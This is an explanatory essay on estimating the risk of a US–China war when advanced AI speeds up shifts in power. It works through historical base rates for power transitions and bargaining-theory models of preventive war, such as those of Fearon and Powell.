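# Adjusting historical war rates for the speed of AI-driven power shifts

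## What is a war rate for power transitions, and why would AI change it?

A war rate for power transitions measures how often wars have broken out while one leading state was catching up with another. Forecasters use it as a starting point for estimating the chance of war between the United States and China. They have little else to use, because wars between the strongest states are rare and each has its own complex causes. Most past transitions took decades because they depended on population growth, industrialisation and the slow build-up of armies and fleets. Advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, might shift power between states within a few years. Applying the old rate to such a fast shift assumes that speed doesn't affect the chance of war, but a good deal of theory holds that it does.

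### Base rates, reference classes and power transitions

A base rate is how often an event happened in a set of past cases, called the reference class, and it serves as the starting point of a forecast. Someone forecasting whether a bridge will open late could use the last twenty bridges by the same builder or every bridge in the country, and the rate may differ between the two. The choice matters more for wars, because there are few cases and scholars disagree about which ones to include.

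A power transition is a period in which a rising state approaches or overtakes the leading state in power. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*. He held that peace is most secure when one state is clearly stronger than the rest, and that war becomes most likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with it.

This contradicts the older intuition that evenly matched states deter each other. It also explains why China's growth worries people who see nothing warlike in any particular Chinese policy. Kim and Gates (*Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*, 2015) note that comparisons between China today and Germany a century ago have become routine.

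### From a period to a year and back

Transitions last for different lengths of time and forecasts stop at different dates, so a forecaster needs a common unit. The usual one is the annual war rate: the chance of war in a year, given that none has happened yet. Call it q. The chance of getting through one year in peace is 1 − q, and if q never changes, the chance of getting through T years is that number multiplied by itself T times. So the chance P of at least one war in T years is

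P = 1 − (1 − q)^T

and, going the other way,

q = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

*Great power conflict*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of two wars a century, which suggests a rate of 2% a year. At that rate, the chance of 80 years of peace is 0.98 to the power of 80, or about 20%, so the chance of at least one war is about 80%.

Dividing 80% by 80 years would give 1% a year, half the true rate. The error is small when the total probability is low (10% over ten years is 1.05% a year, not 1%) and grows as that probability rises.

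The formula assumes that the rate is the same every year and that whether war breaks out in one year doesn't affect the chance of war in the next. The 80,000 Hours profile acknowledges that neither is true. It prefers an estimate that allows for war having become less likely, which gives 45% over 77 years, or 0.77% a year. At that constant rate, the risk over the 27 years from 2023 to 2050 would be 19%, but the profile reports 22%. This gap would make sense if the estimate blends a high possible rate with a low one, because such a blend puts more of the risk in the early years.

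For AI the constant rate is a more serious problem, since the worry is about a few dangerous years. When the rate varies, the forecaster multiplies the chances of peace year by year. Ten years at 1% carry a 10% chance of war. Raise three of those years to 5% and the ten-year figure doubles to 20%. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Forecasters start with a base rate, then adjust it for evidence about the present case. This adjustment is easiest to calculate in odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 10% chance of war is odds of 1 to 9.

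University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* gives the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, which is that the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. For war, the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if war is coming than if it is not. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10% and learns that one side has called up its reserves, which is three times as probable before a war as in a crisis that ends without one. The odds triple from 1:9 to 3:9, so the probability rises to 25%, not 30%. Starting from 50%, the same evidence would raise it to 75%.

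The ratio is easy to get backwards if we count how often wars had some feature but not how often peace had it too. 80,000 Hours cites a count in which 88% of the wars between 1816 and 1980 began between neighbours, but most neighbours do not fight. The 88% is useful only alongside the share of peaceful pairs that were also neighbours.

Bayes' rule can also compare claims about the rate itself, such as that the annual rate is still 2% or that it has dropped to 0.5%. The chance of eighty years without a war is 20% under the 2% rate and 67% under the 0.5% rate, a ratio of about 0.3. Someone who initially thought the two claims equally likely should now put about 23% on the old rate. That is well below 50%, but it leaves plenty of room for the possibility that the world has been lucky since 1945. 80,000 Hours reaches a similar view and finds it hard to go below about 15% for the claim that war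 remains as likely as ever.

### Three questions about war that are easy to confuse

Allison's often-quoted count of 12 wars in 16 power transitions gives the share of transitions that ended in war. Calculating the risk per year also requires knowing how long the transitions lasted.

How often great powers fight at all is a different question, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as a war. Levy (2002), in *War and Peace*, put the average over five centuries at one great power war a decade. These wars became much less frequent over that time, with three in the twentieth century and arguably none since 1945. The doubtful case is the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other. The 80,000 Hours example's figure of two wars a century counts only what Levy calls general wars, which involve at least two-thirds of the great powers and kill more than 1,000 soldiers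 in battle per million people.

| Wars in the reference class | Frequency | Annual war rate | Chance of at least one in 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great power wars, past five centuries (Levy) | one a decade | 10% | over 99.9% |
| Great power wars, twentieth century (Levy) | three a century | 3% | 91% |
| General wars, Levy's list (via 80,000 Hours) | two a century | 2% | 80% |
| General wars, average of seven studies (via 80,000 Hours) | 1.5 a century | 1.5% | 70% |

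The top row cannot describe the present, because at 10% a year the chance of eighty years without such a war would be about 1 in 4,600. The choice among the other rows matters a lot in practice. A limited war over Taiwan that killed several thousand Americans and Chinese would be a great power war by most definitions, but it would not be a general war unless most of the other great powers joined in. So the popular 2% figure leaves out the kind of war many people have in mind when they ask about the United States and China.

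Neither count gives the probability of a US–China war by a given date. That probability concerns one pair of states and depends on the threshold for what counts as war. The 80,000 Hours estimate is about a 30% chance of a war before 2050 with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side. Those four countries make six pairs, so the US–China share must be smaller than the total, though probably well over a sixth of it. Converting a rate for great powers in general into a rate for this pair requires judging how the risk divides among the pairs, a step forecasters often skip.

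### Why AI might change the rate

The main reason AI would change the war rate is the speed of the power shifts it could cause. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems help engineers build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. It quotes MacAskill and Moorhouse, two researchers on the effects of advanced AI, who think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" is likely if developers keep scaling up with no agreement to slow down. It also cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

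If one country gained much more from AI than its rival, its relative power would grow. Organski's theory traces national power to population, the economy and political capacity. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that AI affects these inputs, which makes it a natural subject for the theory, but the paper's analysis is conceptual and does not estimate a war rate. 80,000 Hours describes a more direct military route, in which a country that learned to track or disable its rival's nuclear arsenal would suddenly upset the balance of power.

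A state that sees this coming may be tempted to start a preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be relatively weaker later. Its rival could promise to behave well once it is stronger, but cannot bind itself to keep that promise. Theorists call this the commitment problem.

AI could also change which state is rising. In the usual story, China closes in on the United States. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines the opposite case, in which American AI systems give the United States a decisive advantage and its adversaries consider war to prevent that. The rising state, meaning the one whose relative power is growing, is then already ahead. A widening American lead is not a power transition by Organski's definition, and historical cases of challengers catching up may be a poor guide to it. The paper proposes that the United States make credible commitments not to trample its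 adversaries. According to the paper, this would be hard if they are very confident of what is coming and more promising if they are unsure, which it sees as more realistic.

These claims are open to serious doubt. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against an opponent with superintelligence, and other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. AI might even make war less likely by helping to monitor arms control agreements or giving states a way to make binding promises.

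Doubts about the technology matter less than they seem to, though. Rendall and colleagues observe that fear of a first strike can make states quick to attack in a crisis even when the fear has no basis. AI capabilities are also much harder to count than planes or missiles, which makes it easier for each side to misjudge the other. So a forecaster has reason to expect a higher war rate, but should use a method that could also produce a lower one.

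### The proposed adjustment and its difficulties

The adjustment splits the annual war rate from past power transitions into wars caused by commitment problems and wars caused by everything else, such as accidents, misjudgements and the pursuit of glory. It multiplies only the commitment-problem part by m, the factor by which a faster shift raises or lowers the rate of those wars, and then adds the rest back. For example, if the rate is 2% a year, half of it comes from commitment problems and m is 3, the new rate is 1% + 3 × 1% = 4% a year. These inputs are placeholders, and any worked figure is an illustration because there is no published method for this step that scholars agree on.

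Scaling historical war rates is difficult even before choosing a value for m. If half of all past transitions ended in war and each lasted thirty years, the annual rate would be 2.3%. Applying that annual rate to a ten-year transition lowers the chance of war to 21%, because there are fewer years in which to fight. Assuming instead that the risk per transition is constant keeps the chance at 50% and raises the annual rate to 6.7%. The same history supports both readings, and their estimates differ by a factor of more than two without any assumption that speed itself is dangerous.

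A war rate taken from past power transitions already includes the wars that shifting power provoked, some of them during fairly quick shifts. A forecaster who raises that rate because China is rising counts the rise twice, once to choose the reference class and once as evidence. The rise adds new information only to the extent that it is faster than the past cases.

Starting from a published forecast of US–China war avoids the choice of reference class, but a percentage alone doesn't show whether the forecasters already accounted for advanced AI. If they did, multiplying their number to adjust for AI would count it twice, and if they didn't, leaving the number unchanged would omit it.

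## How often have power transitions ended in war?

The usual estimate is that three out of four power transitions ended in war. It comes from Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who called the danger the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Athens's rise and the fear it caused in Sparta. The phrase is now used in diplomacy. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Is US War With China Inevitable?* describes Xi Jinping asking Donald Trump at a recent meeting whether their countries could overcome the trap. Lynch (2024) gives the same figure to a military readership in *The Future of Great Power Competition*. Other counts give lower figures, and much of the difference comes from which cases they include.

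### Allison's sixteen cases

The *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists sixteen cases since the late fifteenth century in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling one. Twelve ended in war. The exceptions are Spain's challenge to Portugal in the 1490s, the American overtaking of Britain in the early twentieth century, the Cold War, and Germany's rise within Europe since 1990.

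According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the team found its cases by reading broad histories and works of political science, noting every rivalry they described between a major rising and a major ruling power, and comparing each with specialist accounts. Where historians disagreed, it relied on *The New Cambridge Modern History*. The team counted a conflict as a war if at least 1,000 people died in it each year, the threshold in the Correlates of War database, political scientists' standard list of wars. The Center acknowledges that there is no agreed measure of national power, so the team had to judge which powers were rising and which were ruling.

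Those judgements have changed. MacDougall's (2017) review of Allison's *Destined for War* notes that Allison cited 11 wars in 15 cases until 2014 and 12 in 16 from 2015. The book then replaced one peaceful case with another, which left the total unchanged. The project's website also listed 14 candidate cases, of which 7 had led to war. Adding them all would give 19 wars in 30 cases, or 63%.

The political scientist Steve Chan, in RSIS's *Thucydides’ Trap* (2019), finds that Allison's list omits both violent and peaceful transitions. It includes Sweden's challenge to the Hapsburgs but not Prussia's war with Austria in 1866. It counts Germany's peaceful overtaking of Britain and France, but not China's overtaking of Britain, France, Russia and Japan, or Japan's of Britain, France and the Soviet Union. Adding those seven peaceful cases would lower the share of transitions that ended in war to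 12 in 23, or 52%. Allison could fairly answer that China did not threaten to displace France from anything France ruled, but by that standard it is hard to see why Germany after 1990 qualifies.

The Thucydides Trap project has no fixed test for which powers count as "ruling" or "rising", as researchers at New York University found when they tried to replicate it. Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, also points to selection bias. General histories focus on rivalries that ended in great wars, so a list of cases drawn from them probably includes a larger share of the transitions that ended in war than of the peaceful ones.

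The Belfer Center replies that it sought every case, so selection bias does not arise. This holds only if the list is complete, and the Center cannot be sure of that with fourteen candidate cases still waiting. Even a complete list would be less useful for forecasting than for history, because past transitions are a small sample of what such situations can lead to. The Cuban missile crisis could have ended in war, and the crisis of July 1914 could have ended without one. Allison seems to accept some of this. According to Hanania, he acknowledges in an appendix to the book that the data might not withstand statistical scrutiny.

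### From twelve in sixteen to a yearly rate

The periods in the Belfer Center file are too loosely defined to convert its twelve wars in sixteen cases into a yearly rate. The file dates the Ottoman challenge to the Hapsburgs only to the "16th and 17th centuries" and counts it as one war, though the two powers fought three separate rounds of war between 1526 and 1699. It also counts the German case as a peaceful outcome, although that case is ongoing.

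A forecaster therefore has to assume how long a transition lasts to get an annual rate. A 75% chance of war per transition is about 2.7% a year if the transition lasts 50 years and 5.4% if it lasts 25. Lynch observes that competition among several great powers runs for decades and centuries, which supports the lower rate.

A better method would divide the number of wars by the number of peaceful years in which one could have started. Transitions that ended in war contribute only the years before the fighting, and those could be few: Charles V's election as Holy Roman emperor alarmed France in 1519, and the two were at war by 1521. Suppose the twelve wars began fifteen years into their transitions on average and the four peaceful transitions lasted fifty years each. That would be 12 wars in 380 years, or 3.2% a year. (The durations are invented for illustration, because the file has no consistent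 start dates.)

Sixteen cases are also too few to estimate the rate of war precisely. If every transition had the same independent chance of war, twelve wars would give a conventional 95% interval for that chance of roughly 48% to 93%. If the chance were 48%, twelve or more wars would occur only about one time in forty. For a 50-year transition, the two ends of the interval correspond to annual rates of 1.3% and 5.1%.

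Even this interval is too narrow, because the cases are not independent. The Hapsburgs appear in three of the first four cases. After Charles V defeated Francis I of France, Francis sought an alliance with the Ottoman sultan, so France's war with the Hapsburgs helped cause the Hapsburgs' war with the Ottomans. The Second World War is the outcome in both the German and Japanese cases. If the sixteen cases contain only as much information as twelve independent ones, the interval widens to about 43% to 95%. Intervals of this kind also don't account for choosing the wrong cases, which could matter more, since adding Chan's cases alone changes the central estimate by 23 percentage points.

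### What the statistical studies found

Researchers who follow Organski have run their own tests, which measure power instead of relying on historians to identify the rising state, and their reference class differs from Allison's. DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Roundtable XII-2*, stress that the Thucydides Trap and power transition theory are not the same, though two contributors come close to accusing Allison of repackaging the theory.

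The best-known test is in *The War Ledger* (1980), by Organski and Jacek Kugler. They compared the strongest states in pairs, over periods of roughly twenty years between 1860 and 1975. One state overtook the other in ten cases, and five of those ended in war. None of the other ten cases did. A 50% chance of war over twenty years is equivalent to 3.4% a year.

The contrast between five in ten and none in ten is more useful than Allison's list, which has no comparison group of states that were not in transition. But the sample is so small that the 95% interval for five in ten runs from 19% to 81%. The five warring pairs also cannot be five independent events, because the study drew on only four wars (the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars).

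*Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (Houweling and Siccama, 1988) raised "very serious objections" to the test procedure, but its own test still found that overtaking helped to predict war between great powers. The size of the effect is disputed. 80,000 Hours notes that most other analyses find a smaller effect than Allison's, and that the result depends on the data and on how a transition is defined.

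The theory predicts war mainly from challengers who are dissatisfied with the existing order, so a forecaster who thinks China is dissatisfied would want the war rate for such challengers alone. However, DiCicco and colleagues report that J. Patrick Rhamey, who defends the theory, concedes that researchers have not settled how to measure dissatisfaction. These shares also do not show whether the faster transitions were the ones that ended in war.

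### How often great powers fight, with or without a transition

Another approach is to count all wars between great powers over a long period, not just those during transitions, which gives far more events. Houweling and Siccama (1992), in *Escalation to world war*, cite Levy's count of 119 wars between 1495 and 1975 that involved at least one great power, 64 of which had great powers on both sides. Those 64 wars work out to about 13% a year, somewhat above the rounded one-a-decade figure. Very few of them grew into world wars. The familiar 2% a year comes from Levy's count of ten general wars in five centuries.

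In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset used 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to test a model that the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the mid-twentieth century. In the model, new wars begin at random at a constant rate, averaging one every 1.91 years, and their sizes follow a power law, a distribution in which most values are small and a few are enormous. The model is stationary, meaning that its rules never change, and it fits the historical data well.

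It gives a 43% chance per century, or about 0.6% a year, of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, which had 16.6 million. The figure covers wars between any states, but it is little help in estimating the risk of much smaller wars, such as one over Taiwan that killed 50,000 soldiers.

As the previous section noted, the 80,000 Hours figures of 45% by 2100 and 22% by 2050 do not fit a constant rate of 0.77% a year, but could come from a blend of a high rate and a low one. A 40% chance that the old rate of 2% still holds and a 60% chance of a rate of about a third of a percent would produce both figures. This blend is only an illustration, since other weights may fit equally well. It gives a risk of 1% in the first year and about 9% over ten years, compared with a ten-year risk of 7% at a constant 0.77%. The higher ten-year figure is the better starting point for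 estimates about AI in the next decade.

### What eighty years of peace are worth

No general war has broken out since 1945. Ten general wars in the 450 years before 1945 is a rate of 2.2% a year, and including the eighty years since then lowers it to 1.9%. Combining the two periods assumes that nothing fundamental changed in 1945. The alternative is to use only the years since 1945, but zero wars in eighty years is compatible with any annual rate up to about 3.7%, including the earlier 2.2%.

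Comparing a rate that is still 2% with one that has dropped to 0.5%, as in the previous section, gives an intermediate estimate. Someone who initially gave the two rates even odds expected 1.25% a year on average, and after eighty years of peace should expect about 0.84%. Someone who was 80% sure of the old rate should go from 1.7% to 1.3%, and someone who was 20% sure should go from 0.8% to 0.6%. In each case the peace lowers the estimate by roughly a quarter to a third. The rest of the drop from 2% comes from the person's prior belief about whether the world had changed, so the reasons for expecting a change matter more than the length of the peace.

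80,000 Hours lists four such reasons: nuclear deterrence, the spread of democracy, growth in trade, and international institutions. Democracies have almost never fought each other, and their share of the world's countries has risen from under 10% in 1945 to about half, but this reason doesn't apply to a pair that includes China. Trade does apply, since war would be very costly to both economies, though a determined government can reduce its dependence on a rival.

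Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to expect a lower rate of war for this pair. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) finds mixed European evidence for the idea that wars are likelier when attackers have the advantage. It counts two facts in the idea's favour. Peace among the major powers coincided with the arrival of nuclear weapons, and states with a common border have fought far more often than separated ones, which is mildly reassuring for two countries with an ocean between them. Allison's list also fits the nuclear explanation, since both cases since 1945 are peaceful, compared with two of the fourteen before. If the four peaceful cases were scattered at random among the sixteen, both of the cases since 1945 would be peaceful only 5% of the time.

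Two cases are weak evidence, and much else changed in 1945. Organski thought that nuclear weapons did not deter war at all, according to Houweling and Siccama. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that nuclear deterrence and military technologies that favour the defender leave more room for peaceful change than in earlier transitions, and cites the end of the Cold War as a major shift in power without a great power war. It allows for one exception, in which a single power gains a foolproof offensive capability, but considers this unlikely soon because advanced technology spreads quickly. People who worry about AI and nuclear forces have this exception in mind, so a forecaster who lowers the war rate because of deterrence should be ready to reverse part of that reduction if AI weakens deterrence.

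Clauset's results suggest caution about any large cut to the historical war rate. Clauset defines a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, the deadliest quarter of wars. There were 19 of them from 1823 to 1939 and only 5 from 1940 to 2003. But when Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, 62% contained a stretch at least as quiet as the later period. The postwar pattern would have to last about another hundred years to be statistically distinguishable from chance. Even having no large wars after 2003 would shorten that by only a few decades.

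This test can easily miss a change confined to the strongest states, because it includes wars between states of every kind. The postwar decades stand out because the strongest states have avoided fighting one another, while wars between states in general have not become rare. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) lists 38 wars between states since 1946, out of 95 since 1823, though the number of states has also grown greatly.

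The rate should not fall too far, for two reasons. If the Korean War counts as a great power war, the record since 1945 is one war in 81 years, or 1.2% a year, rather than none. The peace also included some very near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace and both sides sent up fighters. 80,000 Hours uses this episode to show how easily a war might have started. A rate of about 1% a year for general wars looks reasonable on this evidence, with 0.6% and 1.3% as plausible alternatives.

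Allison's figure should not simply get the same discount, because the two peaceful cases since 1945 are already among the sixteen.

### The candidate rates side by side

The first four rows give the risk for one pair of states in the middle of a transition. The others give the risk of a war somewhere in the world, so the two groups estimate different quantities. The ranges in the first three rows assume transitions of 50 and 25 years.

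| Source | Events counted | Period | Implied annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison's list, from the Belfer Center | 12 wars in 16 transitions | Late 15th century to the present | 2.7% to 5.4% |
| Allison's list plus the 14 candidates in MacDougall | 19 wars in 30 transitions | As above | 2.0% to 3.9% |
| Allison's list plus Chan's seven peaceful cases, from RSIS | 12 wars in 23 transitions | As above | 1.5% to 2.9% |
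| Organski and Kugler | 5 wars in 10 overtakings | 1860–1975 | 3.4% (20-year periods) |
| Levy's list, via Houweling and Siccama | 64 wars between great powers | 1495–1975 | 13% |
| Levy's list, via 80,000 Hours | 10 general wars | Past five centuries | 2% |
| Clauset | Wars between any states with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War | Model fitted to 1823–2003 | 0.6% |
| 80,000 Hours, lowered for the long peace | Major great power wars | Forecast for 2023–2100 | 0.77% on average, perhaps 1% at the start |
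| Postwar record alone | No great power wars, or one if Korea counts | 1945–2026 | 0% or 1.2% |

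## Why does bargaining theory say that the speed of a power shift matters?

The counts of past transitions don't distinguish a shift that took ten years from one that took a hundred. Bargaining theory gives a reason to expect their risks of war to differ. The theory starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides want, so two states that fight have missed a bargain that would have left both better off. Lake and Wan (2025) write in *Paradigm Shift* that this view began to take shape in the mid-1990s, and that widely used textbooks have since adopted it in place of the older view that states fight for victory.

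### Why there should always be a deal

Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 1 in total. If they fight, the rising state wins all of it with probability 0.4 and the declining state with probability 0.6, and each loses 0.1 from the fighting. The rising state's expected payoff from war is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the declining state's is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. These add up to only 0.8 because fighting destroys 0.2. Both states therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives the rising state between 0.3 and 0.5 to war. In general, if the rising state wins with probability p, and the rising and declining states lose r and d from fighting, both prefer any split that gives the rising state more than p − r and less than p + d. The width of this range is r + d, their combined losses from fighting.

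In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), Fearon asked why rational leaders would miss such a deal, and found essentially two answers. One is private information. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not prove them without revealing its war plan. So Russia held out for terms that Japan would rather fight than accept.

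The other answer is the commitment problem, which can defeat a deal even when both sides know all the facts.

Some scholars add a third explanation for war, that certain things, such as holy places, cannot be divided. Powell replies in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that two states could draw lots for an indivisible territory, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the deaths and destruction. They don't do this because the loser of the draw could refuse to hand over the territory, which is again a commitment problem.

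### Why a rising state's promise is worth little

In the same dispute, suppose everyone knows that the rising state's win probability will jump from 0.4 to 0.8 next year and stay there. From then on, the rising state could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting, so it wouldn't accept less. It could promise to accept 0.4 forever, but nothing would hold it to that promise. The declining state can therefore expect at most 0.3 from next year on, while it could get 0.5 by fighting now. The rising state can offer everything this year as compensation, but that doesn't make up for getting 0.3 instead of 0.5 in every later year.

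In Fearon's account, the declining state strikes "because it fears the peace it will have to accept", not because it fears that its rival will attack it later. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to drive hard bargains with the United States, which depended on that oil.

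This can happen even if neither side is greedy, mistaken or secretive. The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than give way, the rising state would gain no extra leverage from its new strength, and there would be no reason for a war today.

### Powell's condition, step by step

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, gives an exact condition for this kind of war. The disputed territory yields benefits worth 1 in every period. States value next period's benefits at δ times the same benefits now, where δ is the discount factor. With one-year periods and a discount rate of 2% a year, δ is 1/1.02, or about 0.98. Holding the territory forever is therefore worth 1/(1 − δ). The rising state's probability of winning a war is p now and p + Δ in the next period. A war settles the dispute permanently, and its costs, d and r, reduce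 the two states' benefits in every period from then on.

If the declining state fights now, it gets

(1 − p − d)/(1 − δ).

If it does not fight, it can at best have everything in this period and, from the next period on, everything except what the rising state could then secure by fighting:

1 + δ[1/(1 − δ) − (p + Δ − r)/(1 − δ)].

Multiplying both by 1 − δ turns them into shares. War gives the declining state 1 − p − d, and peace gives it at most 1 − δ(p + Δ − r). War is better when the first number is larger, which rearranges to

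δΔ > (1 − δ)p + d + δr.

When states care a lot about the future, δ is close to 1, the first term on the right almost vanishes, and the condition becomes roughly Δ > d + r, meaning that the shift in one period must exceed the combined costs of war. With a win probability of 0.4, costs of 0.1 each and a 2% discount rate, the rising state's win probability would have to increase by more than 21 percentage points in a single year. If the balance of power does not change, the condition cannot hold, however hostile the two states are.

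The condition is strong because it compares war with the best peace the declining state could get. If it holds, and both sides know the facts and act rationally, no series of offers can prevent war. Peace is possible but not certain when the condition fails.

Powell finds the same structure in models of coups and civil wars, where a government is temporarily weak and the rebels know that it will soon recover. Powell's 2006 article extends the argument to wars that start because striking first is an advantage. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to attack first, which amounts to an immediate shift in power. If war destroys a fifth of the value in dispute, no deal will hold once a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it attacks first than when it is attacked first. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone have caused many wars.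 European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had been at peace with the same weapons until that July.

### Shifts that take many years

Hardly any state gains 21 points in a year. Real shifts build up, and a declining state can look ahead further than one year. To extend Powell's reasoning to a shift that takes T years, suppose the rising state hands over everything until year T. From then on it can secure p_T − r by fighting, where p_T is its win probability in that year, so the declining state's best possible peace is worth 1 − δ^T(p_T − r). War now is worth 1 − p_0 − d, where p_0 is today's win probability. No fully peaceful outcome exists if

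δ^T(p_T − r) > p_0 + d.

With T = 1, this is Powell's condition. For longer periods, it covers cases of war that the one-year version misses. If the win probability rises from 0.4 to 0.8 over ten years, the gain is 4 percentage points a year, about a fifth of what the one-year condition requires. But 0.7 discounted over ten years at 2% is 0.57, which is more than 0.5, so the declining state would rather fight now than accept even the best peace.

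Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, proved a general result along these lines for shifts that last any number of periods. Krainin found that relatively slow shifts can lead to war if they persist, and that the war may come only after a delay. This brings the bargaining models closer to Organski's theory, which is about transitions that take decades.

The delay is easy to reproduce. Suppose everyone foresees that the win probability will stay at 0.4 for twenty years and then climb to 0.8 over the next ten. The declining state has no reason to fight in the first year. It loses nothing by waiting while the balance is still, and it puts off the costs of war. It would fight around year twenty, just before the balance begins to move. For a forecaster, this means that the risk from an expected shift need not appear when people first see it coming. If the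 timing is well understood, the risk gathers near the start of the fast stretch. (If the timing is uncertain, the declining state may move earlier so as not to miss its chance.)

### The example with different costs and discount rates

For a rise from 0.4 to 0.8, the condition depends on how long the shift takes, what war costs, and how heavily the states discount the future. With costs of 0.1 each, it holds when δ^T × 0.7 > 0.5. The shift must therefore take less than about 17 years at a 2% discount rate, or about 7 years at 5%. The table gives the limit for other values.

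| Cost of war to each side | Longest shift at a 2% discount rate | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 26 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 0.10 | 17 years | 7 years | 3.5 years |
| 0.15 | 8 years | 3.4 years | 1.8 years |
| 0.20 | never | never | never |

In the last row, war costs each side 0.2, so the rising state could secure 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 after the shift. The declining state gives up the same amount by fighting today (0.4 + 0.2). Any delay makes the later 0.6 worth less, so the condition fails even if the shift takes only a week.

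The speed of a shift therefore matters only if the total shift exceeds the total costs of war. If a forecaster expects AI to move the win probability by 10 percentage points, it should matter little whether this takes two years or twenty, unless the costs of war would be very low. The win probability can't rise by more than 1, so the condition can't be met if war would destroy more than the value in dispute, as nuclear retaliation could.

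Above that minimum, speed works through a threshold, so the model doesn't support assuming that a shift ten times faster carries ten times the risk. Cutting a shift from 60 years to 40 changes nothing in this example, because the condition fails for both even if war costs nothing. At a 2% discount rate, a shift over 20 years meets the condition if war costs each side less than about 0.08. That limit rises to 0.14 for a shift over 10 years and 0.17 for one over 5 years, and it can't exceed 0.2 at any speed. The first few halvings below 20 years therefore matter most, and a shift over one year is hardly more dangerous than one over three.

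The declining state must also see the shift coming. A breakthrough that surprises everyone gives no one a reason to fight beforehand, although it may cause a new dispute afterwards. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains that the theory is hard to test statistically because it depends on what leaders expect.

### Is economic growth fast enough?

In a 2004 article, Powell repeats a remark from his earlier book that the shifts in military power produced by differences in economic growth look too small to cause war in this way. He adds that plausible numbers for such simple models are extremely hard to find.

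A rough calculation suggests that differences in economic growth shift power too slowly to meet the theory's condition for war. Suppose a state's win probability equals its share of the two rivals' combined output, and two equal economies grow at 6% and 2% a year. The faster one gains about 1 point in the first year, far below the roughly 20 points that the one-year condition requires when war costs each side 0.1. Longer periods don't help either. After twenty years the win probability is 0.68, and the condition is still far from being met.

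The same growth rates do meet the condition if each side's costs of war are only 0.02 and the rising state starts with a share of 0.2, which grows to 0.44 in thirty years. Krainin's result matters most for wars that leaders expect to be quick and to have low costs.

Powell's remark is also hard to reconcile with the view of the historian A. J. P. Taylor, quoted by Fearon, that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Either those leaders expected to lose few lives and little wealth in a war, or they feared something faster than growth, such as a rival's army reforms, or Taylor was too sweeping. If Powell is right, commitment problems between growing economies caused few past wars, so they account for only a small part of the historical war rate, and multiplying that part by m leaves it small. But a shift driven by advanced AI might be the first in a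 long time to cross the threshold, and a multiplier on the old rate would then understate the rise in the risk of war.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and claims that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of war then. Fearon's logic alone does not establish that the shift would be large enough to exceed the costs of war, or that a rival would expect it early enough to act, and the post's argument requires both.

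### How firm is the threshold?

The figure of 17 years is a lower limit on when shifts become dangerous, because Powell's condition assumes a very accommodating rising state. This state hands over everything during the shift and afterwards takes only what it could get by fighting, so the declining state keeps all the savings from avoiding war.

Fearon's own model has the rising state making the demands. Each year it takes as much as it can without provoking a war, which leaves the declining state no better off than if it had fought. With costs written as shares, the declining state attacks if

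δ(p₂ + d) > p₁ + d,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's win probabilities this year and next. Here the costs of war hardly deter anyone. The declining state expects to do as badly next year in peace as in war, so by fighting now it pays the costs only one year earlier. At a 2% discount rate and costs of 0.1, a gain of just over 1 point a year is enough. For a steady rise from 0.4 to 0.8, that covers any shift shorter than 40 years. With costs of 0.2 each, where Powell's condition never holds, Fearon's holds for shifts of up to about 33 years.

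Real bargaining presumably falls somewhere between the two. A rising state that wants to avoid war has good reason to leave its rival some of the gains from peace, but it can't promise to keep doing so for decades. And no government could hand over everything in the meantime. If the rising state could offer at most 0.7 of what is in dispute until the shift ends, the limit in the first example would rise from 17 years to 35. It seems safest to read Powell's condition as identifying the shifts that would be dangerous under almost any bargaining, and to assume that slower shifts also add some risk.

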